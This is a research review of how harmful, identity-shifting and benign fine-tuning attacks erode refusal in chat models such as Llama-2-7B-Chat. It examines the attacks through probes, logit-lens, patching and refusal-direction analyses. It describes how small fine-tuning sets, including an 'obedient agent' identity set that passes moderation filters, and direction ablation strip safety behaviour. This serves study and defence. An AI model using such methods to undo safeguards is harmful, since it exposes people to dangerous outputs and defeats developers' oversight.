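# Do different harmful fine-tuning attacks break safety through different internal routes?

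## Refusal in chat models and three kinds of fine-tuning that weaken it

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Developers also train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. If a user asks how to rob a bank, for example, the model apologises and declines. Researchers call the released model, before any further training, an aligned model. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to a particular job. Anyone who can download a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can fine-tune it, and several companies sell fine-tuning as a service, running the training on examples the customer uploads.

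Three kinds of fine-tuning can undo refusal in chat models. Explicit harmful fine-tuning trains the model on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. Identity-shifting fine-tuning uses examples that contain nothing openly harmful but give the model a new, obedient identity. Benign fine-tuning uses ordinary data, such as general instructions or maths problems, and often weakens refusal unintentionally. In each case the model answers requests it used to refuse, but it is harder to tell whether the same internal changes are responsible. This matters because a defence designed around the damage from harmful examples may be useless against other kinds of damage.

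### Ten examples were enough

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) cover all three kinds in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They worked with two models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through the company's service, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose weights are public. They wrote 330 harmful test requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. This is stricter than the usual attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, because a partial answer can score below 5.

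The harmful examples came from a public collection of red-teaming dialogues, in which people had deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Fine-tuning on ten of them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama-2-7B-Chat reached 50.0% after ten examples and about 80% after fifty. Training on ten examples updated Llama's weights only five times, whereas its safety training had used thousands or millions of data points.

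The identity-shifting set was ten conversations written by hand. In some, the model restated its new identity as an absolutely obedient agent. In others, it agreed in a fixed opening phrase and then carried out a harmless request. Neither OpenAI's moderation filter nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the ten. At test time the researchers kept the identity instruction in place and worded each request as in training. The instruction alone does not explain the results, because both models scored 0% with it before the training. These results do not show how the trained models would behave without these cues.

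For the benign case, they used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general instructions with answers. For Llama, they also used LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about images. A single pass through the data raised the rate every time.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
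| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples (highest rate over several training lengths) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The rows differ in system prompt (the standing instruction placed before the conversation) and training length, so the table supports only a rough ranking. It does show that benign data did much less damage than the other two kinds.

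All of this evidence concerns the models' outputs. Qi and colleagues suggested that benign fine-tuning weakens refusal either because the model forgets its safety training or because training for helpfulness works against it, but they tested neither explanation. A later survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, puts harmful and benign fine-tuning on one scale, the share of harmful examples in the uploaded data, with benign fine-tuning at zero. That is a sensible way to describe what a provider faces, but a gradual increase in the share of harmful data need not produce a gradual change inside the model. Benign datasets also differ in their effects. In the survey's own measurements, training on film-review sentiment barely changed the harmfulness of the model's answers.

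Fine-tuning still weakens refusal in newer models. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models on a hundred harmful examples, after which the models refused at most 6% of harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned models and found that ordinary data had weakened refusal in 84 of them.

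### How an aligned model refuses

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to score each possible next token. In a chat model, a template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's request to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the answer.

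Refusal forms gradually across a model's layers. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of models from five families. Using states from a few layers in, the classifiers distinguished harmful requests from normal ones with over 95% accuracy. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat (roughly 16 to 24 of 32), the states shifted towards words with a negative tone for harmful requests and a positive tone for normal ones. The late layers turned these into the first words of a refusal or an answer.

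They ran the same tests on base models, which have had no safety training. The early separation was about as good in these models, but the middle step was missing. On this account, a model learns to tell harmful from harmless text during its original training, and safety training connects that distinction to refusing. Safety training may change the weights only a little. In experiments on synthetic data, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* found that three methods of safety training altered the model's feed-forward blocks only slightly, and that the change made unsafe inputs cluster apart from safe ones.

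The signal that triggers refusal has a surprisingly simple form. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtracted one average state from the other:

$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_i^{(l)} - \boldsymbol{\nu}_i^{(l)}$$

Here μ is the mean residual stream at layer *l* and template position *i* over the harmful requests, and ν is the same mean over the harmless ones. This gives one candidate vector for every pair of layer and position. They kept the candidate that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, with the least effect on everything else. Its direction is the refusal direction. To remove it from a state **x**, they subtracted the part of **x** that lies along it, where r̂ is **r** scaled to length one:

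$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

In all 13 open chat models tested, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the refusal direction at every layer and token position sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests.

Other directions can also control refusal. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that cones of directions can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from safety grounds to inability, and found them geometrically distinct. Yet steering with any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much.

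The prompts used to find the direction differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them, so, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledged, the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by examining harmful requests that an aligned model accepts and harmless requests that it wrongly refuses. At the request's last token, the model's states grouped by harmfulness, so accepted harmful requests sat with other harmful requests. At the template's last token, just before the answer begins, the states grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so the same requests sat with other accepted requests.

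Zhao and colleagues then took a harmfulness direction from the request's last token and compared its effects with those of the refusal direction. Adding either one to harmless requests made the model refuse. To distinguish the two directions, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

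A reader of the online post presenting *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* fairly objected that the test counts "No" as a refusal word, although a model that says "No" here has answered the question. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, producing refusal words that suit the context without any general decision to decline. The name "refusal direction" therefore describes the direction's effect on the output. The separation from harmfulness still holds, because the two directions had opposite effects on the same question.

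Fine-tuning could weaken refusal in several ways. It could make the model distinguish less clearly between harmful and harmless requests as it reads them. It could also preserve that distinction but disconnect it from the refusal signal, or let the refusal signal form but override it when the model picks its first words. Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness signal largely survives harmful fine-tuning.

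### Four tools for looking inside a model

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's internal state. Zhou and colleagues' classifiers are probes. The researchers fitted each one on the states for a sample of harmful and normal requests, then scored it on requests it had not seen. A high score shows that the state contains information about harmfulness, but not that the model uses it. The base models' states, for example, separated harmful from normal requests about as well as the aligned models' states did, but the base models lacked the later steps that lead to a refusal.

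*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes it as a misuse of probes to conclude that a model uses a property because a probe can find it, or that the property is absent because a probe cannot find it. Complicated probes may also compute the property themselves from incidental features. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's success is weak evidence about the model.

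A probe fitted afresh on the fine-tuned model tests only whether the information is still there in some form. A frozen probe, fitted on the aligned model and applied without change, tests whether the information is still in the same place and format. Even a perfect score from a frozen probe shows only what information the states carry, as Cao and colleagues stress about their own results. A bad score can also be misleading, because if fine-tuning shifts all the states in one direction, the probe may put every request on the same side of its old threshold while still ranking the harmful ones highest.

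The logit lens decodes an intermediate state as if it were the final one, to show which words that state makes most likely. When Llama-2-7B-Chat receives a harmful request, the top candidates halfway through the model already have a negative tone, several layers before "Sorry" ranks first. In the base model, the same decoding yields neutral formatting words such as "answer". The lens takes little compute and its output is easy to read, but it decodes every state with weights trained for the last layer, so early states come out as nonsense even though they may contain information. It also doesn't show whether later layers use a word that appears at, say, layer 18.

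Activation patching tests whether an internal state causes a behaviour by copying the state from one run into another and checking whether the behaviour follows. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used it on pairs of requests, such as a request to make a bomb and the same request with "pie" instead of "bomb". They copied states from the harmful run into the harmless run, one layer and one position at a time, and measured how far the model's first word shifted from "Sure" towards "Sorry". In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the information about harm moved from the harmful words to the start of the template at about layer 10 and reached the template's last token at about layer 14.

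Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of a patch determines what it shows. Copying activations from a working run into a broken one finds what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying them from a broken run into a working one finds what is necessary to keep it. The two tests can give different results. If refusal needs parts A and B together, repairing A alone won't restore it, even though A matters. If either part is enough, breaking A alone changes nothing because B still produces refusal.

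Researchers also patch between models, copying a state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one as both read the same request. If copying the full state at layer 15 restores refusal, then the layers above can still produce a refusal when given the aligned model's state. This doesn't show that the damage is at layer 15, because the copied state also carries everything that layers 1 to 14 computed. The result also holds only for the kinds of requests tested.

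Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream, or removes it, while the model runs. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma 7B and asked for three benefits of yoga, the model refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous. This shows that the direction can cause refusal, and removing it shows that refusal normally depends on it. But steering cannot show that a given fine-tune weakened refusal by changing this direction. Strong steering may also put the model into states that no real input would cause. And because adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction increases refusals, two interventions, as with fine-tuning, can have the same visible effect through different internal mechanisms.

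### What "different routes" can mean

The claim that two kinds of fine-tuning break refusal by different routes can mean at least three things. It can mean that they change different internal states, so that a probe or a distance measure gives different readings after harmful examples and after an identity change. It can also mean that different parts of the model cause the loss of refusal, or that different repairs work. People infer one of these from another, but those inferences do not hold without further evidence.

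Two fine-tuned models can have different internal states even if they stopped refusing for the same reason. Fine-tuning changes many states, and most of the changes may have nothing to do with refusal. Suppose both models stop refusing because one late layer no longer turns the refusal signal into "Sorry", but one of them has also picked up a new vocabulary and tone. Their states will look quite different despite the shared cause. Barez and colleagues give a related warning that, in comparisons of models before and after training, a feature that seems new may be an old one that the model now represents along a rotated direction. Similar states can also have different causes. Two models can show an equally weak signal at the template's last token when one has lost the information about harm before that point and the other receives it but fails to act on it. Only an intervention such as patching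 could tell them apart.

Knowing the cause of a fault also doesn't reliably show how to repair it. Lee and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that the layer where causal tracing located a fact was not the layer where editing the fact worked best. Refusal could behave the same way, so finding where it can be restored might not show where to protect it. Conversely, a single repair can fix unrelated faults. Reloading the original weights undoes every kind of fine-tuning, but that doesn't show a shared mechanism. A more selective repair that works on all three kinds is better evidence, but it may act downstream of several different faults.

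The three senses are still related. A provider who knows that the distinction between harmful and harmless is still intact when the model reads the request has good reason to try repairing its link to refusal before teaching the distinction again. Cao and colleagues make this point about benign fine-tuning, where a refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the distinction or the link has failed. The repair would still need its own test.

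Differences in how much each kind of fine-tuning weakens refusal complicate all three comparisons. In the 2023 figures for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmfulness rate was 80% after fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples and 16% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. If the internal states of those two models differ, the difference may reflect only how much refusal each has lost, rather than the route by which it was lost. A fair comparison needs models that have become about equally harmful, so Leong and colleagues chose versions with closely matched harmfulness scores before comparing fine-tuning on harmful examples with fine-tuning that changes the model's identity.

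## Harmful examples and an identity change compared in one model

In May 2024 Leong and colleagues made the first direct comparison of how explicit harmful and identity-shifting fine-tuning change a model internally. They chose Llama-2-7B-Chat because its extensive safety training made it refuse reliably, and they trained separate copies on ten examples of each kind. The identity-shifting examples were the ten that Qi and colleagues had written the year before. Qi and colleagues had not released their harmful examples, so Leong and colleagues drew ten requests at random from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, had an uncensored chat model answer them, and checked by hand that every answer complied.

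Both kinds of training raised harmfulness by about the same amount. On the 330 test requests from the 2023 study, GPT-4's average harmfulness score rose from nearly 1 to about 4.5 out of 5, and about three quarters of the answers scored 5. Harmfulness did not notably change when the researchers removed the system prompts used in training, including the one that announces the obedient identity. In this model, then, the effect of identity-shifting training persists without the system prompt, which the 2023 tests had left open. The researchers left those prompts out of the rest of the analysis.

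They divided refusal into three stages: recognising that a request is harmful, starting the answer with words of refusal, and completing the refusal without producing unsafe content.

### Recognising a harmful request

Leong and colleagues define recognition as both detecting a request's harmful features and turning them into a signal to refuse. They built their probes at the template's last token, where their patching experiments had shown that information about harm arrives. At each layer, they subtracted the aligned model's average state over harmless requests from its average over harmful ones to get a vector **d**. The probe takes the dot product of a new state with **d** and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, where a high number means "harmful". They applied the probes to the two fine-tuned models without refitting them. To fit and test the probes, they wrote 110 short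 harmful requests, because many of the 330 test requests mix several intentions in one prompt. They added 110 harmless requests from Alpaca and used half of the combined set for fitting and half for testing. A second test set combined 100 harmful requests from the public JailbreakBench collection with harmless ones from Dolly.

In the aligned model, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests well from about layer 14 to the end. Its results across layers were nearly the same in the identity-shifted model. In the harmfully trained model, the probe also performed well from layer 14, but its performance fell sharply after layer 19. Leong and colleagues concluded that harmful examples disrupt the harm signal in the upper layers, while an identity change leaves it intact.

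Leong and colleagues also describe this as an attack on the recognition stage, which can be misleading, because probes could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones in the middle layers of the harmfully trained model. They suggest using probes at layers 14 to 16 to detect harmful requests in fine-tuned models, since probes there stayed accurate after both kinds of training. The probe also reads the template's last token, where Zhao and colleagues found the signal for refusal rather than for harmfulness, and **d** is the same difference of averages that gives the refusal direction. The signal that fades beyond layer 19 may therefore be the signal to refuse, and the model may still recognize harm at earlier tokens. This reading fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmful training barely changes the harmfulness signal.

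On that reading, the identity-shifted model is the more puzzling of the two. It complies with harmful requests even though its states at the template's last token still separate them from harmless ones up to the final layer, much as they do in a model that refuses.

The difference between the two models probably isn't just due to the words they are about to write. In the last few layers, the state at this position determines the next token. If the model trained on harmful examples is about to begin with "1" or "Here" whether or not the request is harmful, its states for harmful and harmless requests might become more similar for that reason alone, which could explain the drop after training. But the identity-shifted model also begins most answers compliantly, and its two groups of states stay apart.

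It is less clear how much information about harm the upper layers lose. Leong and colleagues scored the probe with F1, which depends on where the threshold lies, and AUC, which depends only on whether harmful requests rank above harmless ones. Lee and colleagues later found that in six other models this ranking largely holds after harmful training, even where the old threshold fails.

### How far the states moved, and in which direction

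Identity-shifting training changed the model's internal states, although the probe barely detected the change. Leong and colleagues gave each fine-tuned model and the aligned model the same requests and measured the average distance between their states at each layer. Harmful training moved the states much further for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Identity-shifting training moved them about equally for both, and about as far as harmful training did for harmless requests. The researchers inferred from this that an identity change shifts the states at right angles to the direction of harmfulness.

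The distances do not establish that. Let **δ** be the shift in a state after training, and let **d̂** be the harmfulness direction scaled to length one. The length of the shift has a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it:

$$\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2 = (\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}})^2 + \|\boldsymbol{\delta}_{\perp}\|^2$$

Measuring the distance gives only the total on the left. If training moved every state by the same amount along **d̂**, harmful and harmless requests would show equal distances and the gap between them would stay the same, even though nothing had moved at right angles to **d̂**. The cosine of the angle between the average shift and **d̂** would directly test whether the shift is at right angles, but Leong and colleagues did not report it. Their probe offers some indirect support. A large common shift along **d̂** would carry many requests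 across the frozen threshold and lower the F1 score, so the part of the shift along **d̂** is probably small compared with the gap between the two groups.

Even a measured right angle would be weak evidence about the mechanism. Each state in Llama-2-7B-Chat is a list of 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A right angle would show only that the identity change is largely unrelated to this one direction, not what the change consists of.

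A later study, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), suggests a candidate. It examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. It ran each model and its original on unrelated web text, then averaged the difference between their internal states over the first few tokens. Decoding this average difference produced words from the training subject, and adding it to the fine-tuned model's states made the model write text resembling its training data. Training had left a constant offset in the model's states, whatever the input. The proposed cause is overfitting to an idea shared by all the training examples. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the offset.

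All ten identity-shifting conversations share the idea of an absolutely obedient agent. Training on them may add that idea to the model's states as a constant offset, which would shift the states equally for harmful and harmless requests, as Leong and colleagues observed. This is a conjecture, since none of the 33 models had undergone identity-shifting training. Researchers could test it by subtracting the average shift from the identity-shifted model's states and checking whether refusal returns. Experiments that steer a model's persona, which a later section covers, come closest to this test.

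The same measurements hint that the two attacks have something in common. For harmless requests, both shifts were of similar length, so each kind of training may produce a general shift, with harmful examples adding a further shift for harmful requests. But Leong and colleagues did not compare the directions of the shifts, which could differ even if the lengths match.

### The first words of the answer

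For the second stage, Leong and colleagues looked at the logits of possible first tokens in an answer. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. Across 210 harmful requests, they collected the 30 tokens that most often ranked highest as the first token, before or after training, and measured how much each one's logit changed. They called a token suppressed if its logit fell by more than 1, and boosted if it rose by more than 1.

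| First token | After explicit harmful fine-tuning | After identity-shifting fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | −14.9 | −6.6 |
| "Sorry" | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| "Unfortunately" | −7.2 | −2.7 |
| Average of suppressed tokens | −7.0 | −3.9 |
| "Here" | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| "To" | +2.3 | +4.2 |
| Largest rises | "1" +12.9, "Below" +5.6 | "Ful" +9.1, "Of" +8.6 |
| Average of boosted tokens | +4.1 | +3.9 |

"I" heads the list because Llama-2's refusals usually begin with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". A fall of 7.0 cuts a token's odds relative to an unchanged token by a factor of about 1,100, and a fall of 3.9 cuts them by a factor of about 50. The 7.0 average covers 11 tokens, and the 3.9 average covers 8. On the eight suppressed tokens in both lists, the averages are 8.0 and 3.9, so the gap is slightly wider than in the published figures.

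Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the chance of a refusal depends on how far the logits of refusal words fell relative to those of compliant words. On the averages in the table, that gap grew by 11.1 after harmful training and by 7.8 after identity-shifting training, so harmful training was not twice as effective at preventing a refusal.

The training data would produce some of this difference without any difference in mechanism. Language models train by lowering the negative log of the probability they give to the correct next token. If *t* is the first token of a training answer, the slope of this loss with respect to the logit *z* of any token *v* is

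$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbb{1}[v=t]$$

where *p* is a token's current probability and the last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Training therefore pushes each wrong token down in proportion to how likely the model thought it was. When an aligned model reads a harmful request, nearly all the probability lies on the opening words of a refusal, so harmful examples push directly against those words.

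Before training, a model refuses far fewer identity-shifting requests than harmful ones, so training on them has less refusal to suppress. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured refusal rates in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before any training, it refused 98% of the requests in their harmful data and only 8% of those in their identity-shifting data. Llama-2-7B-Chat may well have refused more of the identity-shifting requests, but the difference is large enough to explain why harmful examples suppress refusal words more strongly. It is harder to explain why training on identity-shifting examples reduced refusal words at all, yet they fell by 3.9. What the model learned on harmless requests somehow carried over to harmful ones.

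The boosted words partly match the training answers. In the identity-shifting format that *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reproduces, every answer opens with "Of course" and a self-introduction, which fits the rise of "Of". The token "Ful" matches the start of a sentence, "Fulfilling your instructions", in the examples that *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) reprints. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) also says this data adds set phrases to both the request and the answer. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the logit of "I" fell even though some of the reprinted answers begin "I am AOA", using the obedient agent's abbreviated name.

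The rise of "1" after harmful training probably reflects answers laid out as numbered steps, and it isn't specific to harmful data. When Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, its answer to a request about robbing a bank also began with "1."

### Which parts of the model change the first words

Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Leong and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of every block to see how much it directly added to the scores of the boosted and suppressed words.

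The two fine-tuned models were similar in their upper layers. In both, the last layer's MLP made the largest contribution, strongly favouring compliant words while having little effect on refusal words. Attention blocks above layer 23 also favoured compliant words in both models. According to the researchers, these upper-layer contributions overwhelm the refusal signals from the lower and middle layers.

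The two attacks differed mainly in their effect on the MLPs. After harmful training, the MLPs in layers 18 to 23 promoted refusal words less, while identity-shifting training had no significant effect on refusal words through the MLPs. Because layers 18 to 23 overlap with the region where the probe's accuracy drops, Leong and colleagues inferred that harmful examples weaken the refusal signal by changing the output of these MLPs.

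If that is right, both attacks bias the final layers toward compliant openings, and harmful examples also weaken the refusal signal before it reaches those layers. The identity-shifted model would comply because this bias outweighs a refusal signal that is still present. This fits both the probe results and the smaller fall in refusal words.

But the evidence for it is observational. The logit lens shows what a block adds directly to the model's choice of word, but misses its indirect effect through later blocks. Leong and colleagues used activation patching to follow the harm signal through the aligned model, but not to test the causes of failure in the fine-tuned ones. A suitable test would copy the aligned model's MLP outputs at layers 18 to 23 into the harmfully trained model. If this restored refusal there but not in the identity-shifted model, the claim of different causes would be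 much stronger. The block-by-block results also don't show what caused the fall of 3.9 in the identity-shifted model. If the MLPs did not lower the refusal words, the attention blocks may have.

### Completing a refusal

A model that begins with "Sorry, I cannot" may still go on to give the harmful answer. To test this, Leong and colleagues sampled five refusals from the aligned model for each harmful request and cut them off at various lengths. Each fine-tuned model then continued these openings as if it had written them, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged whether the continuations contained unsafe content.

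Even with a refusal opening of 50 tokens, the models still gave around half as many unsafe answers as they did without one. Within 50 tokens, an aligned Llama-2 has typically declined, added that it is only an AI, and begun to explain its ethical guidelines. The proportion was generally higher for the identity-shifted model than for the other model. Adding Llama-2's standard safety prompt, which asks for answers free of harmful content, lowered the figures only a little.

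Given these results, both kinds of training must have changed how the model continues an answer as well as how it starts one. If they had changed only the first word, forcing the model to begin with a refusal would have restored the rest of the refusal.

These results also complicate the account of recognition, because the identity-shifted model keeps a clear refusal signal at the template's last token but abandons a refusal more readily than the model whose signal fades. The probe measures the state just before the answer begins, so it cannot detect what happens at later positions, such as partway through an apology.

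The layout of the identity-shifting answers may explain this. In the version that *Safety at One Shot* reproduces, an answer starts with a stock introduction, restates the request and then carries out the task. A model trained on that pattern may have learned that the opening lines of an answer have no bearing on what follows, so it treats a refusal as another preamble and then carries out the task. The boosted words suggest that the harmful examples go more directly to the answer. Leong and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one could easily do so by shortening or removing the opening of the identity-shifting examples.

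### Training sets that differ in several ways at once

One training set pairs harmful requests with answers from an uncensored chat model, while the other pairs harmless requests with handwritten answers that rely on stock phrases. Any of these features might produce the differences inside the models. To separate their effects, researchers could train one model on harmful requests whose answers open in the obedient agent's style, and another on harmless requests with plain, direct answers. If the drop beyond layer 19 appeared whenever the requests were harmful, regardless of how the answers opened, the harmful content would be the likely cause.

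Harmful training moves the states most for harmful requests, possibly just because only its training set contains such requests. That cannot fully explain the fading signal, because Cao and colleagues later found that ordinary data also moves the states for harmful requests towards the harmless side at the template's last token. Leong and colleagues did not include a benign fine-tune in their comparison, so their results do not show which of the two attacks benign fine-tuning resembles. A copy trained on ten ordinary examples would also have shown how much of the identity-shifted model's general movement comes from any short training run.

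Matching the models by harmfulness was a sound precaution, but an average score of 4.5 is close to the top of a five-point scale. Once a model answers nearly every harmful request, weakening its refusal further can't raise the score much. The harmfully trained model may have gone further past that point than the other model, which would help explain the larger fall in its refusal words. Comparing the two when each still refused about half of the requests would remove much of this doubt.

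Leong and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model and did not examine individual components such as attention heads. They still conclude that the two attacks call for different defences. Their measurements make this plausible, but they did not test a defence against either attack.

### Later work on newer models

Wang and colleagues come closest to repeating the behavioural part of the comparison. They fine-tuned three newer models on explicitly harmful, identity-shifting and ordinary Alpaca examples, then had a language model rate the answers to three sets of harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores across the three sets.

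| Model | Ordinary Alpaca data | Identity-shifting data | Explicit harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.04–1.68 | 1.26–1.75 | 3.54–4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.13–1.69 | 1.00–1.68 | 3.46–4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.00–1.12 | 1.07–1.42 | 3.24–4.59 |

Identity-shifting data did little more damage than ordinary data, and no more on Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it had been about as damaging as harmful examples. Newer safety training may make models more resistant to this particular identity. The difference may also come from the test, since Qi and colleagues kept the training cues in place, which probably helped bring out the new behaviour. Either way, a fair repeat of the 2024 study on a newer model would first need an identity-shifted version that is as harmful as the version trained on harmful examples.

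No published study appears to have repeated the internal comparison on a newer model, measuring what changed inside a harmfully trained version and an identity-shifted version. Wang and colleagues compared the weight changes from harmful and benign data but left identity-shifting data out of that analysis. Lee and colleagues used a frozen probe and patching between models on six newer models, all trained on harmful examples. Cao and colleagues' 138 models had only benign training.

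## Harmful examples in six models, and what happens when layers are frozen

Leong and colleagues studied one model and never intervened on its fine-tuned versions, so their account of harmful training still needed to be tested on more models and with causal interventions. Lee and colleagues did some of both. They used six aligned models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Tulu-3-8B-DPO (which starts from the same pretrained Llama but had different training afterwards), OLMo-2 in its 7B and 13B sizes, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They fine-tuned each on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, and repeated every run with three random seeds. They trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns small additions to them. They dropped a seventh model, Mistral-7B, because it refused only 16% to 18% of harmful test requests before fine-tuning.

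They scored refusal and harm separately. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was fluent and contained a standard refusal phrase, and used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge whether it was unsafe. The two scores disagreed on about a tenth of 91,090 answers, usually because the answer contained neither a refusal phrase nor anything unsafe.

### The ranking survives, but the old threshold fails

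Lee and colleagues fitted a probe on each aligned model at four depths, from 30% to 75% of the way through its layers, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The 200 harmful and 200 harmless test requests all came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection. Taking the harmful and harmless requests from different collections would have made the task too easy. For example, a classifier that looks only at which words appear can separate AdvBench's harmful requests from Alpaca's harmless ones almost perfectly.

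Their main measure was AUROC, the quantity that Leong and colleagues call AUC. It is the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful request gets the higher score:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[s_i > t_j]$$

Here the *s* values are the probe's scores for *m* harmful requests and the *t* values are its scores for *n* harmless ones. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. After the models were trained on 100 harmful examples, the frozen probe's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.995 across all models, depths and seeds. Half the requests were harmful, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The probe's accuracy at its original threshold ranged from 0.50 to 0.95, but was 0.60 or lower in 49 of the 72 settings.

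An example with invented scores shows how both can be true. Suppose the probe classifies a request as harmful if its score is above 0.

| | Scores of three harmless requests | Scores of three harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | −3, −2, −1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Fine-tuned model | −7, −6, −5 | −5.5, −2, −1 |

The probe classifies all six requests correctly in the aligned model. Fine-tuning lowers one harmful request's score by 6.5 and the other five scores by 4. Every score is now below 0, so the probe classifies all six requests as harmless and its accuracy drops to 50%. But the harmful request still scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of harmful and harmless requests, so the AUROC is 0.89. Moving the threshold to −4.5 would raise accuracy to five out of six.

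Something similar happened in the real models. The old threshold was less accurate when fine-tuning had moved the scores further. In a second test with 200 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the threshold's accuracy in some settings of Tulu and OLMo-2-7B was 0.33 or 0.34, almost exactly what a classifier would get by labeling every request harmless.

Such a mismatch can also arise without harmful training. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, applied frozen probes across ordinary public updates to language models, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, though AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058 in the main comparisons. A threshold failure alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost the distinction between harmful and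 harmless requests.

### What is left of the recognition claim

A high AUROC after harmful training doesn't by itself show that part of the model's safety training has survived, because base models score nearly as high as aligned ones. Lee and colleagues fitted new probes on three base models and their aligned counterparts, using identical input tokens. The AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 for the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned ones. Safety training had added at most 0.043. A classifier using only the words of the requests scored about 0.84, so some of the separation doesn't require a language model.

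Most of what the probe detects was probably already there after pretraining, which fits Zhou and colleagues' results for base models. Harmful training could therefore erase everything the model learned in safety training and still leave a fairly high AUROC. But the base-model probes were fitted from scratch, so they don't show that base and aligned models represent the distinction along the same direction.

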